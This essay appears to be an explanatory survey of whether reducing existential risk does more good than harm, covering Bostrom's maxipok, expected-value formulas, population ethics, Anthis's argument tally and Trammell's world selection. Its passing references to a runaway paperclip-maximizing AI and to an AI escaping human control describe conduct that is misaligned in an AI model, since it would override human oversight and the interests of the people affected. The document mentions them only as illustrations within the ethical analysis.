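# Whether reducing existential risk does more good than harm, and how anyone could check

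## The question, and what it would take to answer it

An existential risk is a threat to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, with nuclear war and engineered pandemics as standard examples. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers have argued that reducing these risks does more good than almost anything else a person could do, because so many people could live in the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe. The argument assumes that this future would be worth having. Some writers doubt that, and a few suspect that reducing the risks does more harm than good. Their case depends on events that no one now alive will observe, so it would be hard to confirm even if it were correct.

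Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk is the chance that humanity permanently loses its long-term potential, whether by dying out or in some other way, such as a global tyranny that never ends. Reducing existential risk has a positive sign if it makes the world better in expectation, counting all later effects, and a negative sign if it makes the world worse.

### Bostrom's maxim and the assumption inside it

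In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, can replace the goal of maximizing expected utility with the simpler goal of minimizing existential risk. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) recast this as a rule called maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The case for the rule rests on the number of possible future lives. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least 100 million lives.

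The maxim is a shortcut, which Bostrom (2014) explained with chess in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. Players cannot calculate every line through to checkmate, so they look some moves ahead and score the position by rough features that usually go with winning, such as material, mobility and king safety. Maxipok scores the whole future in the same way, and it works only if worlds that escape catastrophe are, on average, better than worlds that do not. The number 10^16 does not support that assumption, because it only multiplies the average, whatever it is. If future lives were bad on balance, the same tiny cut in risk would bring about 100 million bad ones.

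Bostrom acknowledges the assumption. In the talk, he calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best and gives an exception, which is that someone who saw a large risk of a "hell scenario" might accept slightly more existential risk to make that scenario less likely. In the 2013 paper, he adds that the definition of an existential catastrophe does not require it to be bad all things considered, though he expects most of them to be bad.

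### The basic formula

Charlie_Guthmann (2022), in *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism*, a short forum post, wrote the expected value of the future as a weighted average: the probability of survival times the expected value if humanity survives, plus the probability of extinction times the expected value if it does not. Raising the probability of survival moves weight from the second term to the first, so that

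change in expected value = Δp × (S − E)

where Δp is the increase in the probability of survival, S is the expected value of the worlds saved, and E is the expected value of what follows extinction. Charlie_Guthmann took S as the average over all surviving worlds and, for simplicity, assumed that risk reduction leaves it unchanged. Strictly, S has to be the average over the worlds that the intervention saves, and these need not be typical.

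S − E can be negative because S is low or because E is high. If S is −10 and E is 0, survival is a loss. If S is 50 and E is 60, survival is also a loss, even though humanity's future would be good, because something better would have taken its place. Survival can also be an improvement when humanity's future is bad, as it is when S is −10 and E is −30.

Many discussions set E to zero without comment, as if nothing good or bad could happen once humans were gone. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that an engineered pandemic, one of the larger extinction risks on current estimates, would probably spare animals distantly related to humans, because pathogens do not easily cross between distant species. Wild animals would live on, with whatever pleasure and suffering their lives contain. Another intelligent species might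 also evolve in the billion or so years before the sun overheats the planet. Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and less likely if the catastrophe also kills the great apes. The forum essay *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* adds aliens and artificial general intelligence as possible successors. It notes that someone who thinks nature contains more suffering than happiness could still want humans to survive, if humans are the only ones who could ever do anything about it.

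S is also difficult to assess because the answer depends on what we compare extinction with. If an asteroid killed everyone, a slightly smaller one would have left a ruined civilization, and extinction would look like a minor loss compared with that. Mogensen borrows a solution from the philosophy of death. To judge what a young woman lost when a bus killed her, we imagine that the bus never hit her, not that it gravely injured her and she died a few weeks later. Likewise, we should compare extinction with a history from which its cause is missing as completely as possible. That is a sensible way to value humanity's survival in general, but it may overrate an intervention that only just averts extinction and leaves a wrecked world behind.

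Real interventions also have effects beyond Δp. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, splits an action's value into two parts, one from changing the probability of catastrophe and the other from changing how good the world is if no catastrophe occurs. It gives the example of a strong world government that would cut this century's extinction risk from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make civilization 5% less valuable at every later time. The first part is a gain of 1% of the future's value, and the second is a loss of 5%. Anyone following maxipok would form the government and leave the world about 4% worse off.

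Side effects can also count in favour of reducing extinction risk, since measures against the causes of extinction tend to prevent smaller disasters too. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, argues that global catastrophes which humanity survives would probably make its later history worse. On that view, reducing the sources of extinction risk could be worthwhile even if the future were worse than extinction. Bostrom is less sure. He leans towards preventing smaller disasters, but observes that one might prompt people to adopt safeguards against larger ones.

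### Which risks, and which doubts

Whether reducing existential risk could do more harm than good depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed to define it as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. As Rozendal observes, preventing such an event is then good by definition, and the open question is whether human extinction is one. Bostrom instead defines existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential. His definition covers extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature but dismally flawed civilization, and the later ruin of a good one. Potential is what humanity could achieve, so a pessimist can grant that it is enormous and still expect humanity to squander it or do something terrible with it.

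Most of the dispute is therefore about extinction, since few people would hesitate to prevent an everlasting tyranny. A commenter on Charlie_Guthmann's post pointed out an odd consequence of defining existential risk by value. If survival has a lower expected value than extinction, then making extinction more likely would plausibly count as reducing existential risk.

A doubt about the sign also differs from a doubt about the size of the benefit, though the two often appear together. In the discussion under the forum post *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk*, one participant hesitates because extinction this century may be very unlikely and further catastrophes in later centuries may cut short the future that today's efforts protect. Another puts the annual chance of extinction through nuclear winter at about six in a trillion. If these points are right, they shrink Δp or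 S, perhaps so far that other causes deserve the money, but they don't turn a benefit into a harm. An anonymous commenter in the same thread, who works on reducing animal suffering, doubts the sign. This person fears that artificial intelligence faithful to humanity's present values would carry humanity's indifference to animals, and perhaps to digital minds, into a very large future, and is not sure that this is better than a future in which humanity is destroyed.

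Believing that reducing existential risk does good when it actually does harm is a much worse mistake in practice than overestimating its benefit. An overestimate wastes effort, but work that is harmful on balance does damage in proportion to the effort, and the damage is greater if the future is larger.

### How the sign depends on ethics

Totalism, or total utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. A totalist who expects happiness to exceed suffering will place S above zero. But suppose a unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness, and the future holds ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Then S is positive if w is below ten and negative if w is above ten, so two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about the sign of S because they weigh suffering differently.

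Negative utilitarianism is the limiting case, in which only suffering counts. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected in 1958 that, on this view, using a weapon that killed all humans instantly and painlessly would improve the world. Mogensen points out that this argument leaves out animals. Human extinction would end human suffering, but a negative utilitarian who wants to reduce total suffering also has to consider what would happen to everything else that can suffer.

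Animals also complicate the totalist's answer. Humans displace wild animals, whose lives may or may not be worth living, and breed farm animals in large numbers. The United States alone produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007, and people disagree about whether a broiler's life is worth living.

A third family of views holds that making happy people is neutral. On the procreation asymmetry, adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. The future will contain some miserable lives, so this seems to count against survival: the misery weighs and the happiness does not. Mogensen shows that the inference fails. Take three outcomes:

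| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Since adding happy people is neutral, the first outcome is not better than the second. The third is plausibly better than the second, because Csaba gains four units and Beom-seok loses only two. If so, the first is not better than the third, even though the third adds a life that is not worth living. Treating the addition of happy people as neutral can therefore imply that an outcome is no worse despite some added misery.

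Mogensen shows by a similar argument that benefiting people who exist anyway while also adding a happy person need not make the world better. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may therefore be unable to say that survival is better than extinction, worse, or exactly as good, in which case S − E is neither positive, negative, nor zero.

These are disagreements about value, and evidence about the future cannot resolve them. A commenter on *Reducing x risk might be actively harmful*, another forum post, asked its author to distinguish them from cluelessness, which means having no justified view on which of two actions has the better overall consequences. Knowing that someone is a committed totalist or a negative utilitarian doesn't tell us whether they are clueless or quite certain.

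### Considerations that reverse the verdict

Even with the ethics fixed, further thinking can change whether reducing existential risk seems to do more good than harm. Bostrom calls an idea or argument a crucial consideration if taking it into account would overturn one's conclusions about where to direct effort, rather than slightly adjust them. He gives the example of a hiker who is deciding how much water to pour out to lighten the load, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. One type of crucial consideration, the sign-flipping consideration, turns a positive verdict into a negative one, or the reverse.

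Such considerations can point in opposite directions one after another, in what Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. Deciding whether to vote in a national election is an example. One reason to vote is to help put the better candidate in office. But a single vote almost never decides the result, so the time would be better spent elsewhere. Yet millions of lives depend on the result, so even a chance of one in several million of deciding it is enough reason to vote. But a vote only matters in a close election, and if half the voters back the wrong candidate, then either the candidates are about equally good or voters are poor judges of them. The would-be voter may reply that he judges better than most, but almost everyone believes that, and about half of them are wrong.

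His second ladder concerns public funding for nanotechnology. The benefits in medicine and clean energy favour it, and the prospect of new weapons of mass destruction counts against it. If someone will develop the technology anyway, it is better that responsible people do, which favours funding again. But if the responsible people are already ahead, extra money only shortens the time to prepare. On the other hand, serious preparation may begin only once a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer, so early funding would lengthen the time to prepare. However, superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology but not the reverse, so it is better for nanotechnology to come second. Yet open opposition would antagonize scientists whose cooperation is needed. Each step is reasonable, and Bostrom sees no reason to think that either ladder ends where he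 stopped.

He suggests that ladders are rarer in ordinary life because billions of people have tried to live well and seen the results. A utilitarian cares about outcomes across distant galaxies and billions of years, which nobody has experienced.

Two selection effects bear on whether reducing existential risk does more good than harm, and they are easy to confuse. World selection means that reducing risk mostly saves possible worlds in which the risk was high, and the economist Philip Trammell has argued that these may not be average worlds. Value selection means that groups whose values help them survive, multiply or expand make up a growing share of later populations.

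### The problem of false alarms

Anyone who finds such a consideration convincing has to decide how far to believe it. Bostrom advises restraint because people keep discovering new crucial considerations, so changes in expected value are probably smaller than they appear. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a way to work out how much restraint is right.

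The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that 5% of apparent sign-flipping considerations are real, and that a careful thinker finds 80% of the real ones convincing but also 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 apparent ones, 50 are real and convince the thinker 40 times. The other 950 are spurious and convince the thinker 190 times. Being convinced is thus a sign of the real thing in 40 cases out of 230:

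P(real, given convinced) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 17%

The thinker has respectable judgment and is four times as likely to accept a real consideration as a spurious one. But spurious considerations outnumber real ones by 19 to 1, so the thinker is still wrong about five times out of six when convinced.

Adding a second reviewer helps only if their errors are at least partly independent of the first reviewer's. If the second reviewer has the same error rates but makes errors independently, they also accept 32 of the 40 real considerations and 38 of the 190 spurious ones. The probability that a consideration accepted by both is real then rises from 17% to 32 in 70, or about 46%. If the two share the same errors, the second accepts exactly what the first accepted, and the probability stays at 17%. If the second repeats the first verdict half the time and judges independently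 the other half, the probability is 24%. Similarly, ten people who learned an argument from the same essay and share background assumptions may provide little more evidence than one of them does.

Improving one thinker's judgment would help as much as adding more judges. A single thinker who accepted only 5% of spurious considerations, and still 80% of the real ones, would also be right about 46% of the time. Confidence in a conclusion, given the argument's premises, is a poor substitute for either. Bostrom makes a parallel point about calculations of very small risks. When an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden flaw is usually far greater, and most of the real risk may lie in that possibility. Similarly, an argument can make it 99% certain, given its premises, that reducing existential risk does more harm than good, without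 showing how often arguments of this kind have sound premises.

Doctors can measure the corresponding rates in medicine because they eventually find out which patients had the disease. No one will find out in time which apparent discoveries about the far future were real, so estimates of the 5%, the 80% and the 20% have to come from similar fields where the answers became known. Those estimates apply only to the extent that the fields resemble this one.

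The positive verdict is also untested. Using 5% in the example gives it the benefit of the doubt, and a thinker who dismisses a false alarm is left with whatever grounds there were for the verdict before. Those grounds might be too weak to justify any view on whether reducing existential risk does more good than harm, especially given unawareness, which means not having conceived of some of the possibilities that matter.

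## Arguments that add up the good and bad of survival

One way to judge whether reducing extinction risk does more good than harm is to list the good and bad things that would follow from humanity's survival, give each a weight, and add them up. Several writers have tried this, and their totals disagree. Every total depends on a judgment call, an intuition about how to weigh considerations, which the available evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. Some of these judgment calls change only the size of the total, while others change whether it is positive or negative.

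In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a detailed positive case in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They take a totalist view and judge outcomes by what people would want after much more thought and learning, which may differ from what people want today. On these assumptions, nearly all the value at stake lies in futures where humanity's descendants settle space, because those futures contain far more individuals than Earth could hold.

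### Today's world, multiplied

Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin with a crude forecast in which humanity spreads to other planets largely unchanged, along with its farm animals and wildlife. Human lives look good in the data they cite. Average happiness was 65 out of 100 in one American study that sampled people's feelings during the day, and suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. Neither figure is strong evidence. People may stay alive out of fear or for their children's sake, and someone who calls their life worth living may not be thinking about the balance of pleasure and pain.

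Animals outnumber people, and their lives seem worse. By the article's 2018 figures, there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish alive for every human, and 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms. Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that the average life there is probably not worth living, but this varies by species. They cite the book *Compassion by the Pound*, which gives negative scores to caged laying hens and pigs, and positive scores to beef cattle, dairy cows, free-range hens and broiler chickens. Farmers raise far more broilers than pigs or cattle, so whether the total for farmed land animals is positive or negative may depend only on the disputed score for broilers.

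Wild animals are even more numerous. For each human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Most small species produce many offspring that die young and often painfully, so the total welfare of wild animals may well be negative, though little is known about what these animals feel.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried two ways of weighting human and animal welfare in a simple model of the future. The future comes out good if each individual counts in proportion to its number of neurons, because happy humans dominate the total, but bad if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals then dominate. Taking the square root gives small brains more relative weight, so an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth. No experiment can show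 which rule is right. The model also relies on guesses about the future ratio of insects to humans, the welfare of each, and the chance that people will one day improve wild animals' lives, and changing those guesses can reverse the result again.

The forecast also depends on how people will treat animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are moderately hopeful, because moral concern seems to have widened over history and because plant-based or lab-grown meat may become cheaper to produce than conventional meat. But when they wrote, meat consumption per person had been growing for more than fifty years, with exceptions such as Germany, where it fell from 62.8 kg in 2011 to 59.2 kg in 2015. Moral concern and the harm that people cause can also grow at the same time. Someone in 1920 who looked back on the abolition of slavery and the first laws against cruelty to animals could reasonably have predicted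 that people would treat animals better over the next century, and would not have foreseen factory farming. Even if animal farming ends, something similar could happen to digital minds, which may be harder to sympathize with than farm animals.

On this forecast, then, the sign stays open, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept. Their positive verdict comes from a more abstract argument.

### What future people will want

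The argument compares the preferences of whoever shapes the future with the preferences that people today would have after ideal reflection. The two sets of preferences could be parallel, meaning that future people want what we would want. They could be orthogonal, meaning that future people care about things to which we are indifferent. Or they could be anti-parallel, meaning that future people value exactly what we would abhor. Future people will probably know more, reason better and have longer to think, which favours agreement. If their values drift at random instead, they are more likely to end up orthogonal than anti-parallel, because few of the many things they could want are the opposite of what we want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the orthogonal case with an imaginary runaway AI that cares only about making paperclips and has no particular aversion to flourishing lives, as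 people have no particular aversion to paperclips.

Powerful technology should therefore serve good aims more often than evil ones. But people can also cause great suffering through indifference. Slave owners wanted cheap labour and factory farmers want cheap meat, and in both cases Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the suffering outweighs the benefit. Future victims could be digital minds built to do a job, perhaps in enormous numbers. Nobody knows how such minds would feel by default. Evolution may have made suffering more intense than pleasure in animals. A deadly injury reduces an animal's expected offspring more than a good meal increases them, and an animal that never tired of eating would neglect everything else. Designed minds would not necessarily have this imbalance.

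Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that deliberate effort produces happiness far more efficiently than accident does. A mind designed for happiness might produce orders of magnitude more of it from the same resources than a mind designed for work, which produces feelings only as a by-product. A human body uses about 20% of its energy on the brain. Only part of that energy supports conscious experience, and only part of that smaller amount supports the best moments. A small share of resources controlled by altruistic agents could therefore outweigh a large share controlled by indifferent ones.

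The share of resources that altruists would need depends on how efficiently they can create happiness. Suppose they control 1% of resources and use them to create happy minds. Sadists control a fortieth as much, a ratio that Brauner and Grosse-Holz use elsewhere, and create miserable minds just as efficiently. Everyone else runs workforces of digital minds that suffer mildly. The future is then good only if a unit of resources devoted to happiness creates about 100 times as much welfare as a unit devoted to work destroys. Whether it would depends on how minds that do not exist yet are engineered, and "orders of magnitude" could mean 100 or 10,000.

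The argument also depends on good and bad taking about the same resources to produce. Many people who expect the future to go well think that value is complex, so that a good life needs love, knowledge, freedom and real achievement together, and a universe full of simple bliss would be a poor substitute. Suffering seems to need no such combination, since intense pain is very bad even for a mind capable of nothing else. If a unit of complex value took more than 40 times the resources of a unit of suffering, there would be more suffering than value even if altruists used 40 times as many resources as sadists. Anthis (2022) calls this the complexity asymmetry in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*. He says the opposite is possible in principle, but that he has never heard of anyone believing it.

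Even agreement between us and our descendants might not be reassuring. People who think life is worth having and spreading tend to leave more descendants than people who don't, whether or not they are right. This value selection would have shaped our intuitions as well as those of our descendants. A civilization could reflect for a thousand years, endorse its own expansion, and still be mistaken about whether the happiness of its happiest members makes up for the misery of its most miserable. Asking what we would want on reflection cannot reveal the mistake if our reflection starts from the same bias.

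Many people find totalism's answer to that last question hard to accept. One hypothetical world has one billion people with blissful lives, worth 100 units each. Another has ten billion people in agony, at −100 each, and two trillion people whose lives are barely good, at 1 each. The totals are 100 billion and 1,000 billion, so a totalist prefers the world with the agony. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who rejects it may hold that no amount of happiness can compensate for extreme suffering, but that view is also hard to accept, because it implies that a near-utopia with a tiny chance of one such experience is worse than a mediocre world with none.

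Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that settling space would be good according to a majority of welfarist views, though not an overwhelming majority, and bad according to views that focus strongly on suffering. Counting views does not help anyone choose between them.

### Rescue and side effects

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also tried to estimate whether humanity would relieve more suffering than it causes, using inputs they call wild guesses. They give a 20% chance that the universe already contains things that matter morally and that humanity has yet to recognize, and they suppose that altruists would then spend a quarter of their effort on reducing the suffering they found. They also assume that future people put 40 times as much effort into altruistic aims as into cruel ones. Cruelty then takes up about 2.5% of the combined effort and relief about 5% (20% × 25% × 97.5%), so humanity would relieve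 about twice as much suffering as it causes.

The result is fragile. If altruistic effort exceeds cruel effort by 21 to 1 instead of 40 to 1, harm and relief cancel out. At 10 to 1, humanity creates more than twice as much suffering as it relieves. Halving the 20% guess would also eliminate the advantage. The estimate counts only the suffering that people cause on purpose, although Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect indifference to be a major source of suffering.

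They add that anyone who is pessimistic about humans should usually expect a civilization that replaced them to be worse.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that work to reduce extinction risk has good side effects. Pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and they estimate that preventing these smaller disasters has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. After a collapse, rival states might race to develop dangerous technology. The survivors might also settle on crueller values, since the recent period of moral progress is unusual and too poorly understood for anyone to be sure it would resume. They also quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who is more optimistic and thinks a rebuilt civilization would recover most of Earth's altruistic potential. Reducing extinction risk also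 tends to involve arms control, disease surveillance and cooperation between governments, which make war and other disasters less likely.

A pessimist can't simply count these side effects as gains, because a collapse would make humanity less likely to ever settle space, which is an advantage on a sufficiently pessimistic view. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote two writers focused on suffering who remained doubtful. Lukas Gloor tentatively thought that the gains in stability and values did not make up for raising the stakes to a cosmic scale. Brian Tomasik stopped supporting work on risks other than AI because some of them, such as malicious biotechnology, seemed to have a real chance of killing everyone and not just causing chaos. A practical objection is that if cooperation between governments does most of the good, promoting it directly would probably do more than getting it as a by-product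 of preventing extinction.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk from causes other than AI seems "robustly positive". "Robustly" is too strong, because their own model's result switches between positive and negative depending on how neurons are weighted, and their estimate of rescue depends on guesses about the ratio of kindness to cruelty. Their argument supports a conditional conclusion, that the work looks extremely valuable to people who value creating happy lives and trust their descendants' judgment. For the most sceptical reader they can construct, someone with firm and unusual moral views who cares mainly about suffering, they think the work is probably neutral or "somewhat unexciting".

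### A longer list

Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, which studies the expansion of moral concern, thinks that earlier writers considered too few arguments. He lists 23. Six favour a good future, six favour a bad one, and 11 could count either way. The arguments on the two sides often start from the same subject:

| For a good future | For a bad future |
|---|---|
| Violence, disease and poverty have declined | Humans have a long record of harming each other and animals |
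| People want good more than they want bad, and technology helps them get what they want | People also want power, status and revenge |
| Evolution can favour altruism, especially towards later generations | Evolution tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
| Beings that can suffer may usually have the power to protect themselves | Beings that can suffer may usually be powerless |
| Cooperation benefits those who take part | Agents can gain by threatening to cause suffering |
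| If moral facts exist, future people may discover and follow them | Wealth does not reliably make people happier |

People cite factory farming both for and against the view that humanity's survival would do more good than harm. Nobody set out to make animals suffer, which suggests that the worst harms are accidents and that people will do better as they gain control over the effects of their actions. But humans could end factory farming and choose not to, which suggests that they will knowingly tolerate great suffering for a modest benefit. Both arguments rest on the same facts, and how much weight each gets depends on whether the reader thinks knowingly tolerating a harm counts as intending it.

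Anthis gives each argument a positive or negative score and combines the scores in various ways, using his own estimates and other people's. The total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% of the time, weakly positive 30% of the time, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how the total varies with who does the scoring and how the scores are combined, not how likely a good or bad future is.

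The rule for adding up scores can by itself change whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose one argument scores +8 and two others score −3 each. Added directly, they come to +2. On a logarithmic scale, which compresses large scores, the +8 becomes about +3.2 and each −3 becomes −2 (taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus the score's size and keeping its sign), so the total is about −0.8. Choosing the linear scale means assuming that one powerful argument can outweigh several ordinary ones, and we can't tell from the subject matter whether it can.

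The arguments also overlap, so the same evidence could be counted twice. Historical progress, for example, is partly the result of good intentions. Anthis divides such evidence among the headings by a rough sense of where it fits. He also moves his estimate towards those of people who disagree with him, so his final view is not independent of theirs, and any agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. He advises readers to be very skeptical of all such numbers. He concludes that the expected value of human expansion is not highly positive, and that this is reason enough to prioritize improving the quality of the future over increasing its size.

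### When nobody knows

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, starts from the premise that people today cannot predict anything about how good the world will be thousands or millions of years from now. Forecasts in most fields become unreliable within decades. The preprint also uses the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can know today what people will only discover later. If nothing about the long-term future can be predicted, every possible utopia seems as likely as an equally extreme dystopia, and the expected value of that future is zero. Preventing extinction is then valuable only because it saves people who are alive now.

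One objection is that this is too neutral, because human lives are rarely so bad that it would be better never to have lived, and human biology may keep it that way. The preprint replies that future populations may consist largely of animals and digital minds, and that we can be less confident their lives will be worth living.

To see what ignorance does to the case for action, the preprint adapts a cost model that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published in 2017:

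cost per life-year saved = C / (N × L × R)

C is $250 billion, the cost of bringing health systems around the world up to international standards. N is the number of extinction-level biological catastrophes expected this century without that investment. L is the number of life-years lost in such a catastrophe, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie put at 10^16, almost all of them in the future. R is the reduction in risk, 1%. They estimated N in three ways, each with an upper and a lower bound, which gives six estimates of the cost per life-year. The benchmark is $100 per life-year, roughly what the top global health charities achieve according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. With the original inputs, five of the six estimates are below $100.

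If the long-term future has an expected value of zero, L shrinks to 50 years for each of the eight billion people alive now, or 4 × 10^11 life-years. This multiplies every cost by 25,000. According to the preprint, reducing the risk is then less cost-effective than the health charities on five of the six estimates, often by a factor of more than ten. Under the formula, it can only be more cost-effective if N is above 0.6, which means expecting more than one extinction-level catastrophe every two centuries. Reducing the risk still does more good than harm under these assumptions, but the money would do more good elsewhere.

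The preprint then relaxes the assumption of total ignorance. It imagines 100 possible futures, ranging from one in which every life is good to one in which every life is bad, and asks how likely the better half must be for the investment to beat the charities on at least four of the six estimates. The answer is 50.1%. The model makes it easy to see why such a small change matters. If p is the probability of the better half, spread evenly across it, and the remaining probability is spread evenly across the worse half, the expected number of life-years gained is about

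(p − 0.5) × 10^16

At 50.1%, the figure is 10^13 life-years, a thousandth of the original but still 25 times the life-years at stake for everyone now alive.

The preprint concludes from this that the case for reducing existential risk is quite robust, provided that we are not completely ignorant. But the same formula applies below 50%. At 49.9%, survival has an expected loss of 10^13 life-years, which far exceeds the benefit to people alive today. The break-even point is about 49.996%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a good future to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so the model is robust to doubt about how good the future will be only for people who have already decided which way to lean. Someone who leans very slightly towards pessimism should conclude from it that the investment is enormously harmful.

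The size of the future population matters as well. The preprint gives the probability of good futures needed for the future's expected value to reach 10^14 good lives, the lowest figure philosophers have used to argue that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. The required probability is just above 50% with very large populations and rises to 100% with smaller ones. On one set of long-term population projections, even 100% is not enough.

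### Leaving the decision to successors

If it is so hard to tell whether survival would do more good than harm, perhaps humanity should survive and let later generations work it out. Extinction is irreversible, but survivors could still decide not to settle space. This argument appeals to option value, the value of keeping a choice open so that better-informed successors can make it. The argument works only if those successors know more than we do about what a future in space would be like, judge that future by good values, and act on their judgment. They might have to give up great wealth, and they would have to stop every group that wanted to leave anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a little progress on each of the three conditions is not enough, because successors who fall short on any one will expand regardless.

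They expect many futures to meet these conditions, but mostly the futures that need the option least. Successors with the values and self-restraint to stay on Earth for moral reasons would probably have settled space in a fairly humane way. Indifferent or malicious ones would do most of the damage, and they would not hold back. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up values for settling space, which depend on who is in charge and on which moral view turns out to be right:

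| | Indifferent successors | Good successors |
|---|---|---|
| View focused on suffering | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good successors who adopted the suffering-focused view would stay at home, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The option to stay at home is therefore worth 2.5, but the expected value of survival is still negative because the −100 comes from successors who would never use the option. In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave the value of the future a 90% interval from −0.9 to 0.9 and found that the option was worth 0.07.

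Anthis calls the argument circular because it assumes that humanity will use its options well, which pessimists about survival mostly deny. He also doubts that the choice would stay open, because no one could stop an expansion once self-replicating probes were heading to other stars.

The charge of circularity is fair when someone doubts what kind of people our successors will be, but not when they trust our successors and are unsure how to weigh suffering against happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that a person with the second kind of doubt has good reason to leave the question to people who have had longer to think about it. The amount of option value therefore depends on why someone doubts that the future will be good, and people who expect the worst have the least reason to count on it.

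### Choices that do not depend on the sign

Adding up considerations is more useful for finding actions that make sense whether S − E is positive or negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat extinction through AI separately because an AI that had escaped human control would probably settle space itself, so preventing that kind of extinction affects who fills the universe and how they live more than whether anyone does. They think even their most sceptical reader would probably favour preventing it. *Axiological Cluelessness* makes a similar exception for work on scenarios in which a long-lasting civilization will exist either way and the only question is how good it will be. Anthis would put more resources into widening moral concern, studying digital minds and learning how powerful agents can cooperate.

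Listing more arguments may do little to settle whether the value of human survival is positive or negative. Anthis wrote in 2022 that he had doubted for eight years that the value of human expansion was highly positive, and that very little of the new evidence in that time had come from armchair reasoning, although people had done plenty of it. He expected to learn more from research on cooperation and digital minds and from working through concrete scenarios.

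## Which worlds a risk reduction saves

Adding up the good and bad in humanity's future gives, at best, the value of an average future. But someone deciding whether to help prevent a particular catastrophe needs to know how good the future would be in the cases where their help is what saves humanity. In *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell (2018) argued that those futures may be much worse than average, and that how much worse depends on the catastrophe. He mentions that the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord told him they had not thought of this.

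In Trammell's example, violence may keep declining until humanity is permanently at peace, or some impulsiveness and anger may always remain and keep causing fights, torture and world wars. If the future would be very good in the first case and very bad in the second, a war that ended humanity would mostly prevent bad futures, because such a war is more likely if people stay violent. Asteroids are no more likely to strike a violent species than a peaceful one. Someone who expects a good future on average could therefore support asteroid defence and still oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear attacks.

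The worlds in world selection are different ways our own world might turn out to be, given what we don't know about it.

### The average value of a saved world

Trammell gave no numbers, but his argument is easy to put into a formula. Take a set of hypotheses about what the world is like. For each hypothesis i, let p_i be its prior probability, d_i the amount by which a programme would lower the risk of extinction if the hypothesis were true, and V_i the expected value of the future if humanity survives. The chance that hypothesis i is true and the programme saves humanity is p_i × d_i. Weighting each future by that chance gives the average value of a saved world:

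S = Σ (p_i × d_i × V_i) / Σ (p_i × d_i)

This is the S in the basic formula for the sign, Δp × (S − E), and the denominator is Δp. For now, let E, the value of what follows extinction, be zero. Suppose a programme to prevent war removes the same fraction of the risk under each hypothesis, say half:

| | Peaceful psychology | Violent psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 50% | 50% |
| Value of the future | +10 | −4 |
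| Risk that war ends humanity | 1% | 19% |
| Risk removed | 0.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of saved worlds | 5% | 95% |

The average future is worth +3. But the programme removes 19 times as much risk in violent worlds, so violent worlds make up 95% of the worlds it saves. S is therefore 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−4) = −3.3. Asteroid defence removes the same amount of risk under both hypotheses, so the worlds it saves are worth +3 on average.

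The totals confirm this result. Without any programme, the expected value of the future is 0.5 × 0.99 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.81 × (−4), or +3.33. If the programme removed all the risk of war, humanity's chance of survival would rise from 90% to 100%, but the expected value of the future would fall by about a tenth, to +3.

With equal priors, S drops below zero once the risk in violent worlds is more than 2.5 times the risk in peaceful ones, because 10 is 2.5 times 4. For example, S is negative if war would end 1% of peaceful worlds and more than 2.5% of violent ones. For someone who gives the violent hypothesis a probability of 10%, S is negative only if the ratio is above 22.5. At 19 to 1, they would still value the saved worlds at about +0.5.

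Another way of writing S makes it easier to see what the argument depends on:

S = average V + Cov(d, V) / average d

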